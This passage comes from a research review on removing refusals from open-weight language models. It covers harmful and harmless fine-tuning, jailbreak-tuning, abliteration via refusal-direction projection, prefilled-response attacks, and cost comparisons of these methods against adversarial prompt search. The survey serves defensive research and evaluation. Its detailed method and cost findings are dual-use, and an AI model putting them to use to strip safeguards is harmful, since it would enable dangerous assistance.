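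Protecting this 3% of weights did not preserve refusals when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 examples. They froze the weights that mattered most for refusals and trained the rest. With nearly half of all weights frozen, the success rate was 94%, the same as with none frozen. With two thirds frozen, it was 89%. Freezing helped only when they trained on ten examples. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. If so, the small share of critical weights explains why someone can cut refusals out, but not why fine-tuning removes them so easily.

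### Refusals weakened by harmless data

The freezing experiment used harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Qi and colleagues had found in 2023 that customers who fine-tune a model for innocent purposes can weaken its refusals without noticing. Training on Alpaca raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

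Part of the gap between 16% and 94% for the same model and data source probably comes from the scoring. Wei et al. counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, while the earlier experiment counted only answers with the highest harm score. How the model is trained also matters, and more aggressive training on Alpaca generally did more damage in the 2023 tests.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how much such numbers depend on chance. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on Alpaca and on Dolly, another harmless dataset. They repeated each run five times with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset. But in the most extreme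 case, two runs that differed only in the seed produced models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. Results also varied when they tested a single fine-tuned model several times.

They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same harmless questions, and it lost much less of its safety. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from new content or a new style of answering, and only slightly from the training process itself. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the gradient from a customer's training data with the gradient from examples of refusal. In this experiment, the cosine of the angle between the two was 0.02 for harmless data, which means that they were almost at right angles and the training did not push against the refusals. The cosine was −0.16 for entirely harmful data, which did push against them.

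Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when only a small share of the data is harmful. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples for a simple classification task were harmful, Gemma 3 4B gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of harmful test prompts. This rose to 51.0% with 10% harmful examples, but only to 53.8% with 25%. Accuracy on the classification task stayed at about 94% throughout, so a customer who checked only that task would not have noticed the increase in unsafe answers.

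Harmless fine-tuning sometimes has only a small effect. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that training on summaries of conversations raised harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% on Llama-2-7B-Chat but only from 1.8% to 2.0% on the Gemma model. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than it did. One of the eight is the base version, which never had the same refusal training, and without it the average loss is about 3.1 points. One model lost 14.2 points and another gained 6.2. The models based on Qwen showed no average loss. Harmful examples remove refusals more reliably, so an attacker has good reason to use them.

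### Newer methods and larger models

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, combined fine-tuning with adversarial prompts by training models to give in to a particular jailbreak and then using that jailbreak in their requests. Their main targets were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which customers could fine-tune through the companies' services. They scored answers with StrongREJECT, a test that gives 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a specific, convincing answer. The best version of the method scored close to the maximum on nearly every model. They also tested two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and report that as few as ten harmful examples can remove refusals almost entirely. Fine-tuning an open-weight model took 15 minutes on average.

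The combination matters most when someone restricts the training, such as a company that screens its customers' data. In the open-weight experiments, the simpler methods worked as well as the combination once the training was heavy enough, and nobody can stop someone who has the weights from training that heavily.

Adversarial prompts may also be useful in fine-tuning. In the experiments, jailbreaks that worked better on untouched models also tended to work better after training. Murphy and colleagues suggest that an attacker could first search for good prompts, which takes relatively few resources, and then train on them. But they had few data points and used known types of jailbreak, so the result only weakly supports using gradients to search for prompts.

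Model size has offered little protection so far. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models were more susceptible to harmful examples in most of the model families it tested, although Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that a variant of jailbreak-tuning removed the refusals from DeepSeek-R1, then one of the strongest open-weight models, while preserving the quality of its answers.

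Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an evaluation of a more recent model, which other researchers released in April 2026. They spent less than $500 on computing to fine-tune Kimi K2.5, by Nexairi's account the strongest open-weight language model at the time. Its refusals on HarmBench fell from 100% to 5%. The cost figure is second-hand but plausible given the earlier costs. It is about 200 times what *Badllama 3* reported for Llama 3 70B, so the cost of removing refusals has not kept falling as models have grown.

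### Lost ability, uneven results and memory

Fine-tuning can make a model less capable, though the loss was small in most of the harmful fine-tuning experiments. Yang and colleagues tested their eight models before and after training on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The models' average scores changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points, but some individual scores moved further. Baichuan 2-7B fell from 74.1 to 67.8 on a test of common sense about physical objects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the altered Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 63% and the original 62%. Jailbreak-tuning barely changed the MMLU scores of three OpenAI models but lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score.

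Careless or narrow training can do more damage to a model's general abilities. The published models that Han and Takahashi tested lost an average of 9.5 points on general knowledge and reasoning, about twice their loss on safety. In the 2023 experiments with Alpaca, extra passes through the data did not necessarily make the answers more harmful. Qi and his co-authors suspect that the models overfitted the examples, which lowered the quality of their answers. Developers who fine-tune their own models to find the worst case before release train more carefully, so their results are a better guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve.

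General tests also measure what the attacker wants only indirectly. A model can keep its score on multiple-choice questions and still give wrong instructions for something dangerous. StrongREJECT is more direct because it scores the harmful answers themselves, but an answer can be specific and convincing without being correct.

The variation that Fraser and colleagues found is a bigger problem for researchers than for attackers, who can train several versions and keep the best. A difference of nine points between seeds can hide or mimic the effect of a defence, so comparing methods on one run each gives weak evidence. Harmful examples also seem to give steadier results than harmless ones, at least on older models. In the 2024 experiments, success rates over three runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 2.9 on Gemma.

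Memory is a harder limit. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. Holding the weights would take 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs more memory for activations and gradients. The published file already uses only about 4.5 bits per parameter, so the 4-bit storage that shrank Llama 2-Chat 70B to 35 gigabytes would save little. An attacker without such hardware would have to rent it or choose a smaller model. Searching for a prompt with GCG on the same model would also require loading all the weights and running a backward pass through them.

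## Removing the refusal direction from the weights

Fine-tuning removes refusals by training a model on harmful answers. Abliteration removes them without training or harmful answers. Just before a chat model responds, its activations contain a component that is strong for harmful requests and weak for harmless ones. The model rarely refuses without this component, so an attacker can remove refusals by editing the weights so that the model no longer produces it.

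### The difference between two averages

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the residual-stream vectors for each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector points from the harmless average to the harmful one and, when scaled to length 1, is called the refusal direction, r.

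A difference between averages is by itself weak evidence that the direction causes refusals, because harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in subject matter. Arditi and colleagues therefore deleted the direction from every activation, and the models stopped refusing most of 100 harmful instructions and gave unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction to the activations for 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse those. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The two experiments are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals.

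Some of the 13 models had learned to refuse only by imitation, and others had gone through preference optimisation. This difference greatly affected how well GCG worked, but both kinds of model had a refusal direction.

The refusal direction also helps explain how GCG works. On Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix lowered the strength of the direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. Attention heads are parts of the model that draw information from earlier tokens. With the adversarial suffix, the heads that contribute most to the refusal direction drew less from the harmful instruction and more from the suffix. A successful suffix may therefore suppress the direction for one prompt, roughly as abliteration does for all prompts, although this experiment covered only one suffix and one small model.

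Arditi and colleagues caution that the refusal direction could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. If the same is true after abliteration, the edited model may answer a request that it still represents as harmful.

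### Deleting a direction

To delete the direction r from an activation vector h, one computes the projection

h′ = h − r(r·h).

The dot product r·h measures how strongly h points along r. Multiplying r by this number gives the part of h that lies along r, and the formula subtracts that part.

Suppose h = (4, 3) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Then r·h = 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, and the part of h along r is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). Subtracting it leaves h′ = (1.12, −0.84). The dot product of r and h′ is 0.672 − 0.672 = 0, so h′ has no component along r.

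The vector in this example shrinks from length 5 to 1.4 because it has only two dimensions and pointed mostly along r. A real activation vector has thousands of dimensions. The projection removes one of them and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged, which helps explain why a model can stop refusing and keep most of its abilities.

Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the weights once has exactly the same effect as performing this subtraction every time the model runs. The residual stream is a running sum, so it has no component along r if nothing added to it has one. They therefore applied the projection to the weights whose outputs are added to the stream. The edit requires only the two sets of instructions and no gradients.

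They tested the edit on 159 requests from HarmBench. Three Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 78% and 84% of them. For Llama 2, the result depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With the default system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of the requests and the 70-billion-parameter model to 4.4%. Without it, the rates were 79.9% and 62.9%. Someone who runs a private copy can leave the system prompt out, so the higher figures are more relevant here.

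### One direction or several

Later researchers found more than one direction with these properties. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for directions that cause refusals when added, prevent them when deleted, and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found both single directions and cones, which contain every combination of a few basic directions with weights of zero or more. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the directions worked poorly in cones with more dimensions.

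Five directions at right angles to each other may not be five separate mechanisms. Deleting one leaves the others unchanged at that point in the model, but later layers are nonlinear and can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting either of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers. They then set a stricter condition, representational independence, under which deleting one direction must not change how strongly the other appears in any layer. Several directions met this condition, and deleting any one of them still bypassed some refusals. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them together raised the success rate, and deleting four or more worked more often than deleting the averaged direction of Arditi and colleagues.

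In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) looked for related directions instead of perpendicular ones. They divided the harmful requests into groups with similar activations, computed a direction for each group, and searched for the combination of two to seven directions whose deletion removed the most refusals. They compared this with deleting the averaged direction or one direction found by the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that led to harmful answers.

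| Model | One averaged direction | One optimised direction | Two to seven directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 81.1% | 83.0% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-14B | 74.8% | 45.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.0% | 76.1% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 5.0% | 1.3% | 25.8% |

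Deleting several directions worked best on all eight models, and by a very large margin on the two Llama models. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of directions, because only the combinations went through an extra search guided by a judge of harmful answers. On Gemma-2-9B, a better choice of single direction accounted for most of the gain. Results for the averaged direction also vary with the set-up. Arditi and colleagues reported 22.6% for Llama-2-7B, but Piras and colleagues got 0% when they tried to reproduce it.

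Other findings favour the simpler view that one direction can control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions are needed to both cause and prevent refusals while keeping the answers coherent. For harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction was enough and adding more helped little. Several different directions worked about equally well. But when the model was instructed to refuse everything, even five directions did not reliably control refusal. Each test used only 50 prompts, so it could have missed small differences.

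*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities, and found that each kind had its own direction. Yet adding any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. When directions were deleted instead, several components of refusal remained.

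*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews this dispute and points out that even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions, an attacker may need to remove only one. Much of the evidence is compatible with that view. Wollschläger and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found models in which several directions can each control refusal. The Llama results of Piras and colleagues are the best evidence that removing one direction is sometimes not enough, but they do not rule out a better single direction that nobody has found.

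The dispute matters for defence because having several refusal directions could make refusals either weaker or stronger. If refusal depends on a chain of mechanisms, deleting any one of them breaks it, so each extra mechanism gives an attacker another target. If the mechanisms back each other up, the attacker has to delete them all, and a developer could protect a model by adding more. Gemma 2 2B seems to have some of both, since deleting one independent direction bypassed some refusals and deleting several bypassed more.

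A developer who protects only the averaged direction gains little if the attacker can delete a different one. Young warns that such defences may give a false sense of security, and reports that most published defences against abliteration target methods that estimate a single direction.

### Newer models

Newer safety training could spread refusal over more of the model, which might make abliteration less effective. A variant called Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) works better on the latest models than deleting directions, which works increasingly badly on them, its developer has reported. ARA uses optimisation instead of looking for a direction. It adjusts parts of the weights until their outputs for harmful requests resemble their outputs for harmless ones, while keeping the latter unchanged.

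Young tested the claim in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. Young edited every model with ARA and with three or four direction-based methods. Each edit was limited to 100 trials and could change how the model began its answers to harmless requests only up to a set amount. WildGuard, an automatic judge, then counted the refusals among the answers to 972 held-out harmful prompts.

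The table shows how much higher the newer model's refusal rate was than the older model's, in percentage points. A negative number means the newer model refused less. The direction-based column averages the methods.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
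| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Newer models did not consistently resist removal. From the older to the newer model in each pair, the change in remaining refusals ranged from −1 to +37 points after direction-based removal and from −26 to +34 points after ARA. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. Its two original models refused about equally often, but direction-based removal left far more refusals in the newer one, while ARA did not. In the larger Qwen pair, ARA lost more effectiveness on the newer model than the direction-based methods did. Across the four pairs of larger models, remaining refusals after direction-based removal increased by an average of 12.8 points, with a 95% interval from −13.9 to +39.5, so the data do not establish an overall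 increase.

For an attacker, the refusal rate after the most effective edit matters more than these averages. Before editing, the five newer models refused between 74% and 90% of the harmful prompts. For each model, at least one edit reduced this to 18% or less, and one edit reduced it to 0.6% on Gemma-4-31B. A different edit left Gemma-4-31B refusing 90.1% of the prompts, slightly more than before. Someone who tried only that method would have wrongly concluded that the model resisted abliteration.

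The study probably understates what a persistent attacker could do, because its budget was fixed. Young also tested eight abliterated models that other people had published, and four refused prompts less often than Young's best edit of the same original model. A published version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version. The average ability of these four models stayed within one point of the originals'.

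Chance is a bigger problem for the comparison between generations, because Young ran each search on the larger models only once. When Young repeated the searches on the smallest pair with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and at most 25.2. The repeat runs no longer showed the 14.2-point increase after ARA. Young then used two methods to estimate how much this variation could have affected the other pairs. Only the OLMo increase after direction-based removal was too large to attribute to chance under both estimates.

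No human checked the labels from the automatic judge, WildGuard, which researchers have not validated on edited models and which comes from the same developer as OLMo. With a second judge, the OLMo increase was 32.3 points instead of 36.9, so that result does not depend on WildGuard alone. The choice of prompts mattered more for Gemma. Its increase after direction-based removal came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young compiled. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma model kept 6.8 points fewer refusals than the older one.

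The paired models also differ in size, architecture and training, so even the OLMo result does not show that better safety training caused the resistance. Four of the eight larger models rescale each layer's output in a way that restores part of a deleted direction to the residual stream. This can make an edit less effective even if the model learned to refuse in the same way.

### Changes beyond refusal

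Abliteration usually has little effect on standard tests of ability. Arditi and colleagues tested the largest model of each family before and after the edit on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, and the scores changed by −1.4 to +1.5 points. All five models scored lower after the edit on TruthfulQA, which asks questions whose popular answers are false, with drops of 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test comes close to subjects that models refuse, since it covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories.

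A popular abliterated version of Qwen3.5-27B, with about 216,000 downloads, shows the same pattern. In a 2026 comparison, it scored 83.8% on MMLU and the original scored 84.4%, a difference that could be noise. On two versions of TruthfulQA, it scored 5.8 and 6.9 points lower than the original. Its publisher describes the method as crude, so a more careful edit might have done less damage. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by an average of 40% across seven models by deleting an optimised direction instead of the averaged one. This suggests that part of the damage comes from an imprecise choice of direction.

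A model can lose little ability on average but much more on particular tasks. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) includes school mathematics problems because an error in one step carries through to the final answer, which makes them sensitive to slight damage. Across Young's 42 main edits, the average change over five tests of ability ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. More thorough removal sometimes reduced ability much more. When Young corrected one method for the rescaling in Gemma-4-31B, refusals fell by another 19.9 points, but the model's average ability score was 21.4 points below the original's.

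Removing the refusal direction also helps ordinary users, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Of Young's 42 edited models, 41 did this significantly less than their originals.

Tests of ability can also miss changes in how a model makes decisions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model with an abliterated version of each. All four played a research director who reads reports about a company and predicts whether its share price will rise or fall. They made 21,600 predictions about 60 Polish stocks over 18 weeks. The original models never refused this task, so abliteration had no refusals to remove.

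The abliterated models nevertheless bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Share prices mostly rose during those weeks, but both versions of each model received identical reports, and the difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The abliterated models were no better at predicting prices. They also wrote longer explanations and used fewer words expressing uncertainty.

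Abliteration lowered the Gemma model's stated confidence by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised the Qwen model's by 0.109. Fafuła takes this as evidence that the same edit can have opposite effects on different models, although the Gemma change is tiny. A general loss of ability does not easily explain the results, because the abliterated Qwen model followed the instructions exactly as well as the original, though the abliterated Gemma model followed them slightly less well.

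These results cover one task, in one language, with models from a single publisher whose exact procedure is not fully public. Fafuła made three predictions in advance, and only the one about optimism held up as planned. Packaging can also change a model's behavior. The abliterated Gemma model came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. A change in optimism may not matter to an attacker who wants one set of instructions, but it could matter to someone who lets the model act or make decisions on its own.

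### From compliance to useful help

A model that no longer refuses may still give a useless answer. In Young's experiments on the larger models, a second automatic judge rated 75.1% of the answers that were not refusals as harmful. The length limit cut off many answers, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much help the models would give.

Counting stock refusal phrases is even less reliable, though the tool Young used relies on it to choose between edits. When Young counted these phrases in the first 100 tokens of each answer, the result agreed with WildGuard on average but differed by 7.0 points for a typical edited model. Counting them in full answers gave more refusals than WildGuard, partly because edited models often comply and then add a warning.

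Experiments with computer code separate compliance from ability more clearly. *Willing but Unable* (2026) found that abliteration reduced refusals to zero or nearly zero in code models of three sizes. The largest abliterated model produced syntactically valid code for 95% of the requests in one test set and 96.7% in another. The original model scored 0% on both because it refused and wrote no code, so the comparison measures willingness, not whether the edit improved the code. According to Young, the abliterated models agreed to insert security flaws into programs, but their success rate depended on their size.

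Young also cites an experiment by David and Gervais in which deleting a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Abliteration gives an attacker access to abilities the original model already had, but it doesn't enable a model to do tasks it was too weak to do before.

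## Success, cost and quality compared

Most experiments test either adversarial prompts, such as those GCG produces, or edits that remove refusals from a model's weights, but not both. Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because the models, requests and judges differ. Che and colleagues avoided this problem by running both kinds of attack on the same 74 models.

### Eleven attacks on one family of models

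All 74 models were built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. Sixty-five had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove certain knowledge from a model, in this case biology that could help someone build a weapon. Che and colleagues made 64 of these by applying eight unlearning methods and saving each model at eight points during training, and added one that other researchers had published. The remaining nine were also published models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything.

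The five prompt attacks were GCG; AutoPrompt, an older gradient-guided search; a search that favours tokens to which the model assigns high probability; a method in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt; and a handwritten prompt. Of the six tampering attacks, none of which was abliteration, two adjusted the model's embeddings or later activations, one pruned weights, and three fine-tuned the model. One fine-tuning attack used harmless encyclopedia text. The other two used material related to the harm, one with LoRA and one updating all the weights.

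For the unlearned models, success meant a higher score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. Guessing would give a score of about 25%. The table shows the best version of each unlearning method.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
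| Random Misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |

The best prompt attack recovered an average of 4.5 points across the eight methods, while the best tampering attack recovered 33.6. TAR resisted the attacks best, but the TAR model could barely hold a conversation.

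On 64 of 65 unlearned models, the better of two harmful fine-tuning runs did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks, though each run made at most 16 updates. Che and colleagues then tested a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that the people building the defences had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. An attacker could train for longer on the models where a prompt attack did better, but Che and colleagues did not test this.

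Unlearning favours fine-tuning over prompting as an attack. A model that refuses can still produce the answer, whereas unlearning is meant to remove it, and a short prompt can't put it back. The fine-tuning data consisted of biology papers, so some of the recovered score could be new learning, but probably not much. A single update on 64 examples is far too little training to teach a subject from nothing, yet it raised the scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 points.

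The nine refusal models are more relevant to this comparison. Che and colleagues scored these models' harmful answers with StrongREJECT, and fine-tuning again tended to do better than the prompt attacks. But nine models is a small sample, and all of them come from one small model that is now more than two years old.

### What tampering predicts about prompts

Che and colleagues also asked whether an evaluator could use tampering to estimate how well a model would resist prompts that nobody has invented yet. Harmful fine-tuning gave a cautious upper estimate of the prompt attacks' success, because its own success was usually higher. The success of milder attacks (adjusting embeddings or activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on harmless text) correlated with that of the prompt attacks across unlearned models.

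The correlations were weaker for the UK institute's private attack, although pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted its success to some extent. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case prompt success rose modestly, from 0.77 using only prompt attacks to 0.83 when tampering was included. Among the nine refusal models, Che and colleagues found no clear evidence that tampering correlated reliably with the five prompt attacks, though it did correlate well with a private attack that works over several turns of conversation.

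They also found that three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked on the unlearned models, so the attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses. The largest factor separated the two harmful fine-tuning attacks from all the others. This suggests that fine-tuning, though an effective attack, can succeed for reasons that have little to do with a model's weakness to prompts. Its success is therefore only a rough predictor of whether prompts will work.

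### Forty attempts at each edit

The success of a fine-tuning attack depends on settings such as the size of each update, and poor settings can make a vulnerable model look resistant. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with extra defences. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test.

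Under that limit, each model's StrongREJECT score rose above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. Averaged over the models, ordinary harmful fine-tuning scored 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. A form of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.84 and was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. So for an attacker who can train as heavily as they like, adding a jailbreak to the training raised the average score by about 0.02.

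Hossain and colleagues tuned both an embedding attack and harmful fine-tuning, and on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the embedding attack did noticeably less damage. This qualifies Schwinn and colleagues' finding that embedding attacks can match fine-tuning.

Early tests on larger models gave similar results. Harmful LoRA training raised Qwen3-32B's score to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B's to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. The benchmark shows how reliably fine-tuning works, but it doesn't compare fine-tuning with prompt search or abliteration because it includes neither.

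### When an edit pays for itself

Suppose an edit costs $200 once, and a separate search for each request takes one hour on a rented graphics processor at $2 an hour. The two cost the same when the number of requests n satisfies

n × $2 = $200, so n = 100.

Editing the model's weights is cheaper than using adversarial prompts from the 101st request on, assuming that both methods always succeed and give equally good answers, that running the model costs the same either way, and that the attacker's time is free.

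Searches often fail, so cost per harmful answer is a better measure. If a search costing c succeeds with probability s, each harmful answer costs c/s on average. An edit costing E that makes the model comply with a share q of n requests costs E/(qn) per answer. The two are equal at

n = (E × s) / (c × q).

If searches work half the time and an edit works 95% of the time, the break-even point falls from 100 requests to about 53.

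A universal suffix moves it the other way. One built from 25 requests costs up to 25 × $2 = $50. If the suffix then works on every request, it costs less than the $200 edit however many requests the attacker has. If it works on a share u, and the attacker runs separate searches for the rest, the break-even point satisfies

$50 + n × (1 − u) × $2 = $200.

The edit pays for itself after 375 requests at u = 0.8 and after about 107 at u = 0.3. If the suffix never works (u = 0), the $50 spent on it is wasted, and the edit pays for itself after 75 requests.

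| What the attacker compares | Requests at which costs are equal |
|---|---|
| $200 edit, separate $2 searches | 100 |
| $200 edit, separate searches that work half the time | 53 |
| $200 edit, universal suffix that works on 80% | 375 |
| $200 edit, universal suffix that works on all | never |
| $0.50 edit, separate $2 searches | less than 1 |
| Ready-made edited model, any search | 0 |
| Any edit that costs money, a prefilled opening that always works | never |

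The sixth row covers an attacker who downloads a model that someone else has already edited. This attacker pays nothing for the edit, so even one search for an adversarial prompt would waste money.

The $200 figure matches Lermen and colleagues' 2023 budget for a 70-billion-parameter model, but the cost for an 8-billion-parameter model later fell below $0.50. Hu and colleagues' GCG searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged about 20 minutes, or $0.69 at $2 an hour, and their faster method cost $0.27. On small models, editing therefore becomes cheaper than searching for prompts by the first or second request.

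Counting arithmetic operations gives a similar answer without relying on rental prices. A full-length GCG run of 500 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.65 × 10^17 operations, going by the figure per step in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks*. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. A fine-tuning run that processes 150,000 tokens, more than most of the attacks on a hundred examples would need, takes

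6 × 8 × 10^9 × 150,000 = 7.2 × 10^15 operations.

One full search takes as much computing as 23 fine-tuning runs, so 40 attempts at fine-tuning take less than two searches. Both totals grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the ratio should hold for larger models. Searches that stop early use less computing, and the comparison leaves out any work the attacker does to write or collect training examples. Even so, the example with $200 and 100 requests makes prompt search look cheaper than it is relative to fine-tuning.

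The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the argument that editing makes other attacks pointless, because a prefilled opening requires neither a search nor an edit. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested one on an open-weight model from Moonshot AI for the research group FAR.AI. Asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When the researchers began its answer with the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. Like a universal suffix, that text works across many requests, but nobody had to run a gradient search to find it. The attack that most clearly needs fewer resources than prompt search is therefore often another kind of input rather than an edit.

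### Ability before and after the edit

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure a model's compliance and its abilities together. They asked models 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks and recorded how often each model complied. Separately, they measured its accuracy on the WMDP multiple-choice tests. These questions are mostly harmless in themselves, and the researchers read the answer from the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D, so a refusal could not lower the score. They then multiplied:

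effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

The safety gap is the difference between this number after the safeguards are gone and before.

Suppose two models both comply with 5% of dangerous requests as released and 95% after an edit, but one answers 70% of the test questions correctly and the other 35%. If the score is compliance multiplied by accuracy, the first model's score rises by 0.63, from 0.035 to 0.665, and the second's by about 0.32, from 0.0175 to 0.3325. The edit removes the same share of refusals from both models, but the more accurate model's score rises twice as much.

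Dombrowski and colleagues used fine-tuning or abliteration to remove refusals from Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Effective dangerous capability increased substantially, and the increase was greater in larger models. A developer who releases a stronger model with the same refusal training is therefore relying more heavily on safeguards that are just as easy to remove.

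The product of the two averages is a rough estimate. A model that knows nothing and always complies still scores 0.25 by guessing among four options. Multiplying the averages also assumes that the model complies equally often on subjects it knows well and subjects it knows poorly. And picking the right option is much easier than writing working instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues chose this measure partly because publishing realistic dangerous questions with expert answers would itself be a security risk.

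They also found that abliteration took less computing than fine-tuning and better preserved the models' open-ended answers to harmless questions. When Hossain and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings that made Qwen3-8B's answers look most harmful, without considering its abilities, its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. The model still scored as highly harmful on StrongREJECT, although it had lost most of the ability that would make its help useful. A careful attacker would choose another of the 40 configurations, but would have to test for ability as well as compliance to find it.

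Adversarial prompts don't change the weights, so they cannot cause this kind of damage. The answers can still be poor, as when the universal suffixes made Qwen models write about unrelated subjects.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills, which neither prompts nor abliteration can do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company tested how far this goes. They removed the larger model's refusals and also trained it to be as dangerous as they could. For biology, they gave it a web browser and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on tasks related to creating a threat. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system.

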